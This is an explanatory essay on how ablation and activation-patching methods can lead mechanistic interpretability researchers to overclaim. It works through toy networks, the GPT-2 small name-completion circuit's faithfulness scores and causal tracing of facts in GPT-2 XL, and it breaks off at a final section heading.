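# Overclaiming from weak or lossy interventions in mechanistic interpretability

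## What an ablation does to a network, and what it can show

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its main experimental tool is the intervention. Researchers overwrite some of the numbers inside the network while it processes an input, then compare the output with that of an unmodified run on the same input. An ablation is an intervention meant to remove whatever some part of the network contributes.

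Overwriting a part of a network is a crude way to test whether that part is responsible for a behaviour. It can destroy more than the part under study, leave much of that part's contribution in place, or push the network into a state that no real input produces. A researcher who sees the behaviour disappear and concludes that the part was responsible, without considering these problems, may claim much more than the experiment supports. The conclusion is easy to accept, however. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability, and adds that a drop in performance after an ablation seems a reasonable definition of importance.

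### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that vector. Its attention heads add information that they fetch from earlier tokens. Its MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network of units called neurons) adds something that it computes from the one token's vector alone. For a single token, McGrath and colleagues write this as

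$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the network turns the stream into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the token as the next word.

An activation is the vector of numbers that part of the network produces on a given input, and a component is any part a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Since all components draw on the same running sum, overwriting one head's activation changes the input of everything after it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warn in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that intervening on a whole component therefore affects many causal pathways and may have unintended side effects.

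### What to write in place of the activation

Let $A(x)$ be the activation of component $A$ on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the network's output on $x$ when a researcher sets that activation to $a$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses this notation. The common kinds of ablation differ only in the value they use for $a$.

Zero ablation computes $M_A(x, 0)$. It deletes everything the component contributes, including whatever it adds on every input. If a head adds roughly the same vector whatever the text, later layers have trained with that vector present, and zeroing the head removes it. Zero is also an arbitrary value inside a network, as Miller and colleagues note. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (a 2024 paper on cutting models down to the parts a task needs) describes how zeroing an irrelevant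 component could send relevant components in later layers off-distribution, into activations that ordinary inputs do not produce. In its experiments, which fit this account, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Mean ablation computes $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs $X'$. This removes only the ways in which the input's activation differs from the average, so what the ablation removes depends on the reference set. If every reference input is an English sentence about a landmark, the average still encodes that the text is in English and about a landmark, and the ablation removes only the information about which landmark it is.

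Resample ablation computes $M_A(x, A(X'))$ by replacing a component's activation with the one it had on another input, drawn at random from the reference set. Miller and colleagues note that mean and resample ablation both delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve the information that is constant across them. A resampled activation is always one the component really produces, whereas the mean may be a vector it never produces. However, resampling adds noise. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement activations from 15 other prompts and found that the ablated layer's direct effect on the answer fell to about zero on average but varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

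Noise ablation computes $M_A(x, A(x) + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random vector. The original activation is still part of the sum, and how much of it later layers can recover depends on the size of the noise. Li and Janson therefore class noise ablation as partial. They class zero, mean and resample ablation as total because the value these methods write does not depend on $x$. A common variant of noise ablation adds the noise to the vectors for the input tokens, which disrupts the activations computed from them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that results with this variant are highly sensitive to the noise level. If the noise is too small, the model still produces the right completion.

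Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that the researcher deliberately chooses the source input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and checks the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a specified wrong one. A patch that matters will shrink this difference or turn it negative.

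A patch removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so a component that detects either of those facts has the same activation in both runs, and patching it does nothing. With an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source, the same experiment would pick out components that track the language instead. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss components that register only that the answer should be a country, even if the completion depends heavily on them.

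### Two toy networks

The choice of replacement value can reverse the verdict on a component, and it takes very little network to show it.

Suppose a component outputs $a = +1$ on half of all inputs and $a = -1$ on the other half, and the rest of the network computes $a^2$, so the output is always 1. Zero ablation changes the output to 0 on every input. Mean ablation does the same, because the mean of $+1$ and $-1$ is 0. On either test, the component looks essential. Resample ablation replaces $a$ with its value on another input, which is also $+1$ or $-1$, so the output stays at 1 and the component looks irrelevant.

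Both results are valid because the two experiments test different things. Zeroing shows that the network needs something of size one in that slot, so deleting the component to save computation would break the network. Resampling shows that the output does not depend on which of the two values the component has on this particular input. It would be wrong to conclude from the zero result that the component gives the network information it needs about the input, or from the resampling result that the network would work without the component.

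In the second network, two components both copy an input $x$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the network multiplies their outputs. The product is always $x \cdot x = 1$. If we resample only the first component, using a random input $x'$, the output becomes $x' \cdot x$, which is $-1$ half the time because $x'$ differs from $x$ half the time. Resampling both components from the same $x'$ gives $x' \cdot x' = 1$ again.

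Ablating one component does damage but ablating both together does none, because resampling only one creates pairs, $(+1, -1)$ and $(-1, +1)$, that no input produces. The single ablation shows that the output depends on the two components agreeing, and the joint ablation shows that it does not depend on the value of $x$. Resampling keeps each activation normal on its own but can still make the combination off-distribution, which limits the usual argument that it keeps the network near its normal operation.

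Li and Janson argue that replacing an activation can hurt performance in two ways. The first is deletion, which removes information about $x$ that later computation needed. This is usually the effect an experimenter wants to measure. The second, which they call spoofing, inserts information that is either false, so that the network treats $x$ like some other input, or in conflict with what the intact components carry, so that the network ends up in a state that never occurred in training.

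To get closer to it, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average. Since a constant carries no information about which input is present, any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing. In the first toy network, the best constant is $+1$ (or $-1$) and does no damage, so all the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing.

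In the second network, replacing one slot with a constant $c$ makes the output $cx$, with an average squared error of $1 + c^2$. The error is smallest at $c = 0$, where it is 1, compared with 2 for resampling. Half of the resampling damage was therefore spoofing. No constant in one slot removes the other half, but fixing both slots at 1 would remove all the error. So even under the most lenient ablation, a component can score as important when ablated alone and as unimportant when ablated together with its partner.

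Li and Janson measured the size of this effect in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP layer in turn and recorded how far the model's predictions moved from its normal ones. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resampling. By their accounting, most of what the standard methods measured was spoofing. Resampling did worse than mean ablation here, which is not what one would guess from the first toy network.

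Patching in activations from the same sentence with the names changed came much closer, with a median ratio of 88.9 per cent, but it removes less information, because the two sentences share most of their words. The best constant, fitted to these sentences, and the mean both still supply facts that hold for all of them, such as that a name comes next. That is fine for measuring what information the component provides about a particular sentence, but it is a limitation for any broader question.

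### Lossy and weak interventions

An intervention can thus go wrong by being lossy or weak. It is lossy if it destroys or distorts more than the thing the claim is about. It is weak if it leaves much of its target intact, or if it could easily give the same result were the claim false. Whether either label applies depends on the claim as well as the intervention. Resampling the component in the first toy network is a fair test of whether the sign of $a$ matters, but a weak test of whether the network can do without $a$, because it leaves the size of $a$ unchanged.

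Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) measured the two failures in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* In causal probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations, then use the probe to change or erase that property and see how the model's behavior changes. Their test case is grammatical agreement. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the model should prefer "locks" to "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The intervention should change the grammatical number of the subject without changing that of the nearby noun, "keys".

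To check what an intervention did, they trained a second set of probes on separate data. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention changed its target. For an edit from singular to plural,

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^{*})$$

where $\hat{P}$ is what the second probe reads after the edit, $P^{*}$ is the reading that a perfect edit would give (plural with certainty), and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which for a two-valued property is just the difference in the probability of one value. For an erasure, the goal is a probe reading of fifty-fifty, with a rescaling so that scores still run from 0 to 1. Selectivity is how little else changed:

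$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

with both readings now for the other property, and $m$ the largest shift that was possible from where it started. (In work on circuits, "completeness" can also mean a property of the circuit. Here it is always a property of the intervention.)

Say the edit leaves the probe giving plural a probability of 0.8 for the subject. Completeness is 0.8. Say the probe for the nearby noun gave plural 0.9 before and gives 0.6 after. That is a shift of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores as a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

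$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.67}{0.8 + 0.67} \approx 0.73$$

The ordinary average would be nearly the same as the harmonic mean here, but the two differ when an intervention scores high on one measure and low on the other. With completeness 0.1 and selectivity 1, the average is 0.55 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. Doing nothing is perfectly selective, but its harmonic mean is 0 because its completeness is 0.

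One study tested six methods on five models: BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. It tested only three of the methods on the two larger Pythia models. Every method has a strength setting, and turning it up generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. In the final layer, no method reached perfect completeness without losing some selectivity. At each method's best setting, reliability ranged from 0.106 to 0.98, both on GPT-2. INLP, which finds directions that predict the property and projects them out, had the lowest score. PGD, which changes the activation step by step until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value, had the highest.

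Methods that remove linear directions tended to be much more selective than complete. They are weak in the sense above, so if a model's behaviour survives one of them, that is poor evidence that the model does not use the property. The nonlinear methods, when pushed too hard, were more complete than selective. In the smallest Pythia model, they had their largest effect on the grammar task at settings beyond the most reliable one. Completeness at those settings was near perfect, but selectivity was much lower. A researcher who tuned the intervention for the biggest change in behaviour would therefore have chosen a lossier one than necessary, and would have had a more impressive result to report.

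These results come from one simple grammar task with one property to protect. A high selectivity score there means only that the intervention largely preserved information about the nearby noun's grammatical number. It may have damaged other properties for which nobody trained a probe. The results also don't establish a fixed trade-off between completeness and selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measures and reports perfect completeness for its own method on Pythia-70M and the larger LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, although an older method was more selective on one of the paper's grammar tests.

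### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Even if an intervention has no unwanted side effects, what a researcher can conclude from it depends on the direction of the experiment. For example, an experiment might use a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not.

Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, and if the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, and if the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. This is still the standard reading. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which is used to study models that score other models' answers, lists noising under necessity and denoising under sufficiency. It also describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction.

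Noising and denoising the same component can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. Each component is necessary but not sufficient. If the output needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment in this second case would report that neither component matters.

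Sufficiency is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The clean activation of a late component carries the results of earlier computation, so copying it in brings those results too. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer restores every answer perfectly but doesn't show how the network computed them.

Both terms extend from single components to circuits. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think carries out a given task. Its complement is the rest of the network. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating its complement and checking how closely the output still matches the whole network's. This closeness is called the circuit's faithfulness. It is often measured as the percentage of the logit difference that remains. If the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one is 4 in the whole network and 3 after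 the complement is ablated, faithfulness is 75 per cent.

This tests whether the circuit is sufficient given whatever the ablated complement still supplies. Under mean ablation over sentences that all end in a name, the complement still supplies the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to determine that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it, and that published scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. They show on real circuits that small changes in method can greatly affect the score.

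Researchers also have to choose what counts as "the complement". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of scoring circuits that an algorithm had found in Pythia models. The strict method keeps only the connections the algorithm selected. The looser, more common method keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, and it raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task, varying how common the input words were. The circuits differed in structure but largely worked on one another's inputs, and the tests gave no reliable evidence that they computed anything different. A high faithfulness score therefore does not identify one circuit as the mechanism.

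### From an effect to a mechanism

If researchers zero an attention head and the network stops completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", they have shown that zeroing the head changes the output, but not that the head is how the network looks up the city. The same result would follow if the head merely added a constant that later layers rely on, or if its output had to agree with that of another head. An unchanged completion wouldn't rule out the lookup role either, because the head might be one of two that can each look up the city.

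*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) states that a patch should work if and only if what it patches faithfully represents the concept in the model's own computation. A change in the output shows only that the patch worked. To conclude that the network itself works this way, researchers need separate grounds for thinking that the patch would have failed if the network worked differently, and they need more of these grounds for a stronger claim.

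## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and its 87 per cent score

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described a circuit of 26 attention heads as the mechanism by which GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, 87 per cent of the logit difference between the two names remained. Miller and colleagues, who call this the most studied circuit in any language model, found that its faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. One version of the test, which fits the circuit's description better than the original test did, gives a typical score well above 100 per cent.

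### The task, the circuit and the test

The task is indirect object identification, in which the model must output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3 per cent of prompts.

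The algorithm they propose has three steps. The model finds the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Each step has its own class of heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the word has occurred before and write the position of its first occurrence into the residual stream. At the last word of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Of the other four classes, two provide another way to detect the repetition, one makes the right answer less likely, and one consists of backup heads that take over when a researcher ablates the name movers.

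To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They took a head's activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, inserted it only along chosen routes through the network, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They left the MLP layers alone both here and in the final test. This limits what they can claim for the 26 heads, because the model can't do the task at all without the MLP layers after the first.

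For the final test, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, where a node is one head at one token position. The circuit contains 1.1 per cent of all nodes. The averages came from prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Ordinary prompts all repeat a name, so an average over them would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, and detecting this is part of what the circuit supposedly does. They also averaged within each template separately, which preserved the grammatical role of each word. After the ablation, the average logit difference was 0.46 away from the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13 per cent, which gives the score of 87 per cent.

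Wang and colleagues did not think this score was enough to validate the circuit. If a model runs two copies of a mechanism side by side, either copy alone can pass the test, though a full explanation should include both. So they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the resulting logit differences, which should be close if the circuit contains everything the model uses. They were close when the removed heads were random sets or a whole class. But a step-by-step search for the most damaging sets found some that made the two logit differences differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer, was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, so the faithfulness score gave no reason to prefer the full one.

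One piece of evidence for the proposed algorithm doesn't rely on ablation. If the model tells the names apart by detecting which one occurs twice, repeating both should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result supports the idea that the model uses repetition to choose the name, but it doesn't show which heads are involved.

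### Six choices behind one number

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | The 87 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: the units into which the researcher divides the network | layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons, or finer units | heads |
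| Component type: what the researcher overwrites | nodes (a unit's whole output), edges (one connection between two units), branches (a full path from input to output) | nodes |
| Value: what the researcher writes | zero, mean, resampled, noise | mean |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those outside the circuit's description | specific positions |
| Direction | destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | destroy |
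| Set | the circuit or its complement | complement |

The result of a circuit test depends on the combination of which components are changed and whether the change removes or restores clean activations. To try to test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher can ablate everything outside it on a clean prompt and see whether the behaviour survives, or copy clean activations into it on a corrupted prompt and see whether the behaviour returns. In the second test, components outside the circuit may help restore the answer, because every later component reads the same residual stream and so receives the clean information too. Ablating every connection outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this.

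Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between nodes, but tested it by ablating whole nodes. This left every connection between heads in the circuit intact, including those their description leaves out, so they tested a larger network than the one they described. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the connections outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent.

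The strict test's score is above 100 per cent, which counts against the circuit because faithfulness means closeness to the full model. A circuit at 130 per cent is as far off as one at 70. Miller and colleagues find the result concerning because this version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. It is also hard to predict whether a stricter test will raise or lower a score. The looser test made the Pythia circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied look better than the strict one did, whereas here the strict test gave the higher score.

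Resampling from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated nodes (p = 0.00001), but not when they ablated edges. Scores were also consistently lower when they ignored token positions and ablated everything outside the circuit at every token. Miller and colleagues argue that a score above 100 per cent or below zero would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident, and might have led them to include different connections in the circuit.

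Even minor details changed the result. Prompts that mention the repeated name first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", scored systematically higher than prompts that mention it second. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven three-name prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more. An average over seven prompts is presumably still skewed towards the particular names in them, so it can push the model towards a wrong answer as well as remove information.

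### Averages and single prompts

The arithmetic that turns many prompts into one percentage is a further choice. Let $d_M$ be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and $d_C$ the difference that remains with the complement ablated. Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other. It would be just as natural to work out the percentage for each prompt and then take the average:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C}{d_M}\right]$$

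Two invented prompts show how the ratio of averages can differ from the average of ratios. On the first, the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the ablated model has 2. On the second, the full model has 0.5 and the ablated model has 1. The averages are 2.25 and 1.5, so the ratio of averages is 67 per cent. The separate ratios are 50 and 200 per cent, so the average of ratios is 125 per cent, which would mean the circuit exaggerates the behaviour. On the real prompts, the average of ratios was also substantially higher than the ratio of averages.

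The average of ratios gives too much weight to prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the ablated model's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000 per cent, and Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands. The ratio of averages is much steadier, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the invented example, the circuit falls short by 2 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.5 on the other, so the gap between the averages is only 0.75, while the average size of the error is 1.25.

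This kind of cancelling happens in the real circuit. With the method held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average. An explanation of how the model picks the name ought to hold for each sentence, so this spread counts against the circuit more than any single low average would.

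### A circuit with a known answer

Nobody knows the true mechanism in GPT-2 small, so nobody can check which version of the test is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The weights come from the program rather than from training, so the network's mechanism is known.

Their example is a model called X-Proportion. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head in each, but the program uses only the MLP layer of the first and the head of the second. The dispute concerns the direct connection from the input to that head. The head uses only the position of each token from this connection.

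Token positions are the same in every input, whatever the tokens are. Suppose a connection carries these positions to a head. If a researcher resamples the connection from another input, the head still receives the right positions and the output doesn't change, so the researcher leaves the connection out of the circuit. If the researcher zeroes it instead, the head loses the positions and stops working, so the researcher includes the connection in the circuit.

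Even someone who knows the full program must decide whether working out positions is part of the task or part of the background that the task takes for granted. That decision also affects how search methods are scored. Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods that rely on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resampling circuit instead, and made all three work on individual connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

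### When different scores answer different questions

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and the dispute over token positions is a small example of this. For the name circuit, mean ablation supplies the information that a name comes next, while zero ablation deletes it. On this reading, a high score on one test and a low score on the other don't contradict each other, and neither score is a mistake.

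Miller and colleagues also examined a second circuit, which scores very differently under two legitimate ablation methods. It recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The score is the percentage of athletes for whom the right sport ranks highest, so guessing gives 33 per cent. Mean-ablating the entire model gives roughly that. Resampling the entire model gives 0 per cent, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete in a different sport and push the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0 per cent when only the rest of the model was resampled, although it did far better under mean ablation. It can supply the right sport when the rest of the model is neutral, but can't overcome a push towards the wrong one. Its discoverers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, and Miller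 and colleagues accept that the zero doesn't refute them.

This reading explains the differences between zeroing, averaging and resampling well, but it doesn't excuse everything in the name circuit's record. If researchers describe a circuit as connections at particular token positions, they should ablate connections at those positions, as Miller and colleagues say. Ablating whole heads tests a different, larger circuit. No research question calls for averaging over only seven prompts per template, since more prompts give a better estimate of the same mean. And a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others describes the model poorly, whatever the researcher wanted to know.

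The 87 per cent therefore supports only the narrow claim that these heads keep most of the model's average preference for the right name when the MLP layers are left intact and the other heads are held at their averages over a few three-name prompts per template. A confidence interval around the 87 per cent would account for uncertainty from the limited sample of prompts, but not for any of the choices above.

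### Choosing the least damaging constant

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is better justified than the other methods. They ask how well the model could have done on this task without the component. They attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing, so they consider the fair measure to be the smallest damage that a replacement value with no information about the input can do.

Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when a researcher fixes the component at the constant $a$:

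$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the normal one. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^{*}$ that minimises $g$. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose their replacement without regard to the input at hand, so the expected loss of each is an average of $g(a)$ over the values it uses. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so none of them can do less damage than $a^{*}$. In practice nobody can solve for $a^{*}$ exactly. Li and Janson begin with the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

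The proof is sound, but it makes the method canonical only for someone who accepts the question it answers. Li and Janson admit that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of a component's importance is the correct one, and they rely partly on optimal ablation's usefulness. On the name task, their standard of comparison is patching from the same sentence with the names changed, which keeps most of the sentence intact but takes skill to design for each new task. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from this patching, compared with 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

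Li and Janson also tested whole circuits, searching for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each kind of ablation. Under optimal ablation, the loss was 32 per cent lower than with changed-name patching, 62 per cent lower than with mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than with resampling. A small part of the model seems to account for much more of the behaviour when the rest of the model no longer interferes with it.

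Li and Janson also rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other ablations, a search could find circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 per cent less loss, which makes the hand-built circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29 per cent. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, reasoning that careful manual work had arguably identified the components that matter. This reasoning holds only if the manual circuit is roughly right, which is what faithfulness scores are supposed to test. Someone who doubts the circuit could take the same numbers as a sign that optimal ablation is too lenient.

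This method may be too lenient because the constant is fitted to make the ablated model perform well, and the constant may do so by making the model work in a way it normally doesn't.

Suppose a network has two components, $P$ and $Q$, that can each compute the right answer, and a switch $s$ that determines which of them reaches the output:

$$\text{output} = s \cdot P(x) + (1 - s) \cdot Q(x)$$

On every ordinary input, $s = 1$, so the model uses $P$ and never $Q$. A circuit that consists of $Q$ alone should therefore fail the test. It does fail under mean ablation, which sets $s$ to its average of 1 and so keeps $Q$ shut off. Optimal ablation sets $s$ to 0, because that constant gives the lowest loss. $Q$ then supplies the right answer every time, and the circuit gets a perfect score for a computation that the model never performs.

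Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, but argue that a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms when the task is complex enough, because the redundancy would waste capacity. That may hold in general, but it is harder to apply to the name circuit, whose backup heads do much of their work only after an ablation. A good score under optimal ablation shows that the circuit can do the task in some favourable setting, but not whether the model's normal activity provides that setting.

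### Small circuits in newer models

The problem persists in more recent work. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) studied GPT-2 small and seven newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. His method lightly retrains a model so that a behaviour runs through fewer connections, and cuts the weakest connections during the retraining. A cut connection carries the activation it would have on a matched prompt with a different correct answer. This is a form of activation patching that the paper calls interchange ablation.

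On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method typically left 24 heads, 17 of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. A search on the original model needed 61 heads to reach the same accuracy, including 25 of the 26. Senthil Kumar describes the smaller circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. He also tested the proposed algorithm more directly by swapping the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. In the original model, the answer flipped as the algorithm predicts in 64.5 per cent of prompt pairs, compared with 1 per cent for random connections. This is better evidence for the role of those heads than a faithfulness score, though the prediction failed in about a third of the pairs.

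Scores are most sensitive to the choice of ablation on another task, in which the model documents a Python function and must name its third argument. Under interchange ablation, the final circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B were right on 97 to 100 per cent of prompts. When Senthil Kumar then tried mean ablation on circuits for the same three models, those for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

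A score of 0.00 is worse than guessing, which would give 0.25 with four arguments to choose from. The ablated models must have ranked a wrong argument above the right one every time. The right one is always the third, so a fixed bias toward any other position would produce this result.

The paper gives these circuits' sizes as K = 64 for Gemma-3-1B and K = 512 for both Llama models. If K counts the connections kept, the two circuits that failed kept about 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of their networks, and the one that survived kept about 5.7 per cent. Three circuits are too few to establish a pattern, but these figures fit Senthil Kumar's suggestion that sensitivity grows with the share of the network ablated. Retraining doesn't seem to be the cause, because circuits from the original models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share, and those that withstood a change of ablation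 generally kept most of the network.

Mean ablation is not always the harsher test. Miller and colleagues examined an older circuit for the same kind of task in a small attention-only model. When they ablated its connections, it scored much better under mean ablation than under resampling. Senthil Kumar uses interchange ablation throughout, so his comparisons of circuit size are fair. But his finding that three or four connections carry a behaviour in some Gemma models holds only while the rest of the network has the activations of a matched prompt.

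## Adding noise to locate facts in language models

The name-completion circuit picks out a word already in the prompt, but when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the answer has to come from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find which weights store such facts. They damaged the prompt with random noise, restored one piece of the network's activity at a time, and looked for the pieces that brought the answer back. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts about a subject. Later experiments support their account of what restoring an activation does more strongly than their claim about where facts are stored.

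### Three runs of one prompt

The method, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in the denoising direction. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. They ran each prompt through the model in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researchers save all its activations.
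2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that represent "Space Needle" at the input). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They repeat this with ten samples of noise.
3. In the restored run, they use the noisy embeddings again but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with its clean value. Everything after that point runs without further interference.

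Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. For a restored activation $h$, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, which Meng and colleagues report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the residual stream at each token and layer in turn. Restoring it near the end of the prompt in the last layers worked well, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring it at the last token of the subject also helped, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15, a little under half of what the noise had removed.

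The residual stream at layer 15 contains the output of every earlier layer, so this result doesn't show which of those layers matter. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. But these figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. When they restored the output of a single MLP or attention layer, the effects were "generally negligible".

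They also restored the clean stream at one layer while holding the later MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring higher ones mostly still did. Doing the same with attention produced no such pattern. This is good evidence that the MLP layers in between do something the answer depends on. However, the test combines a clean stream with corrupted MLP outputs, which no ordinary prompt does.

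### From a restored answer to a stored fact

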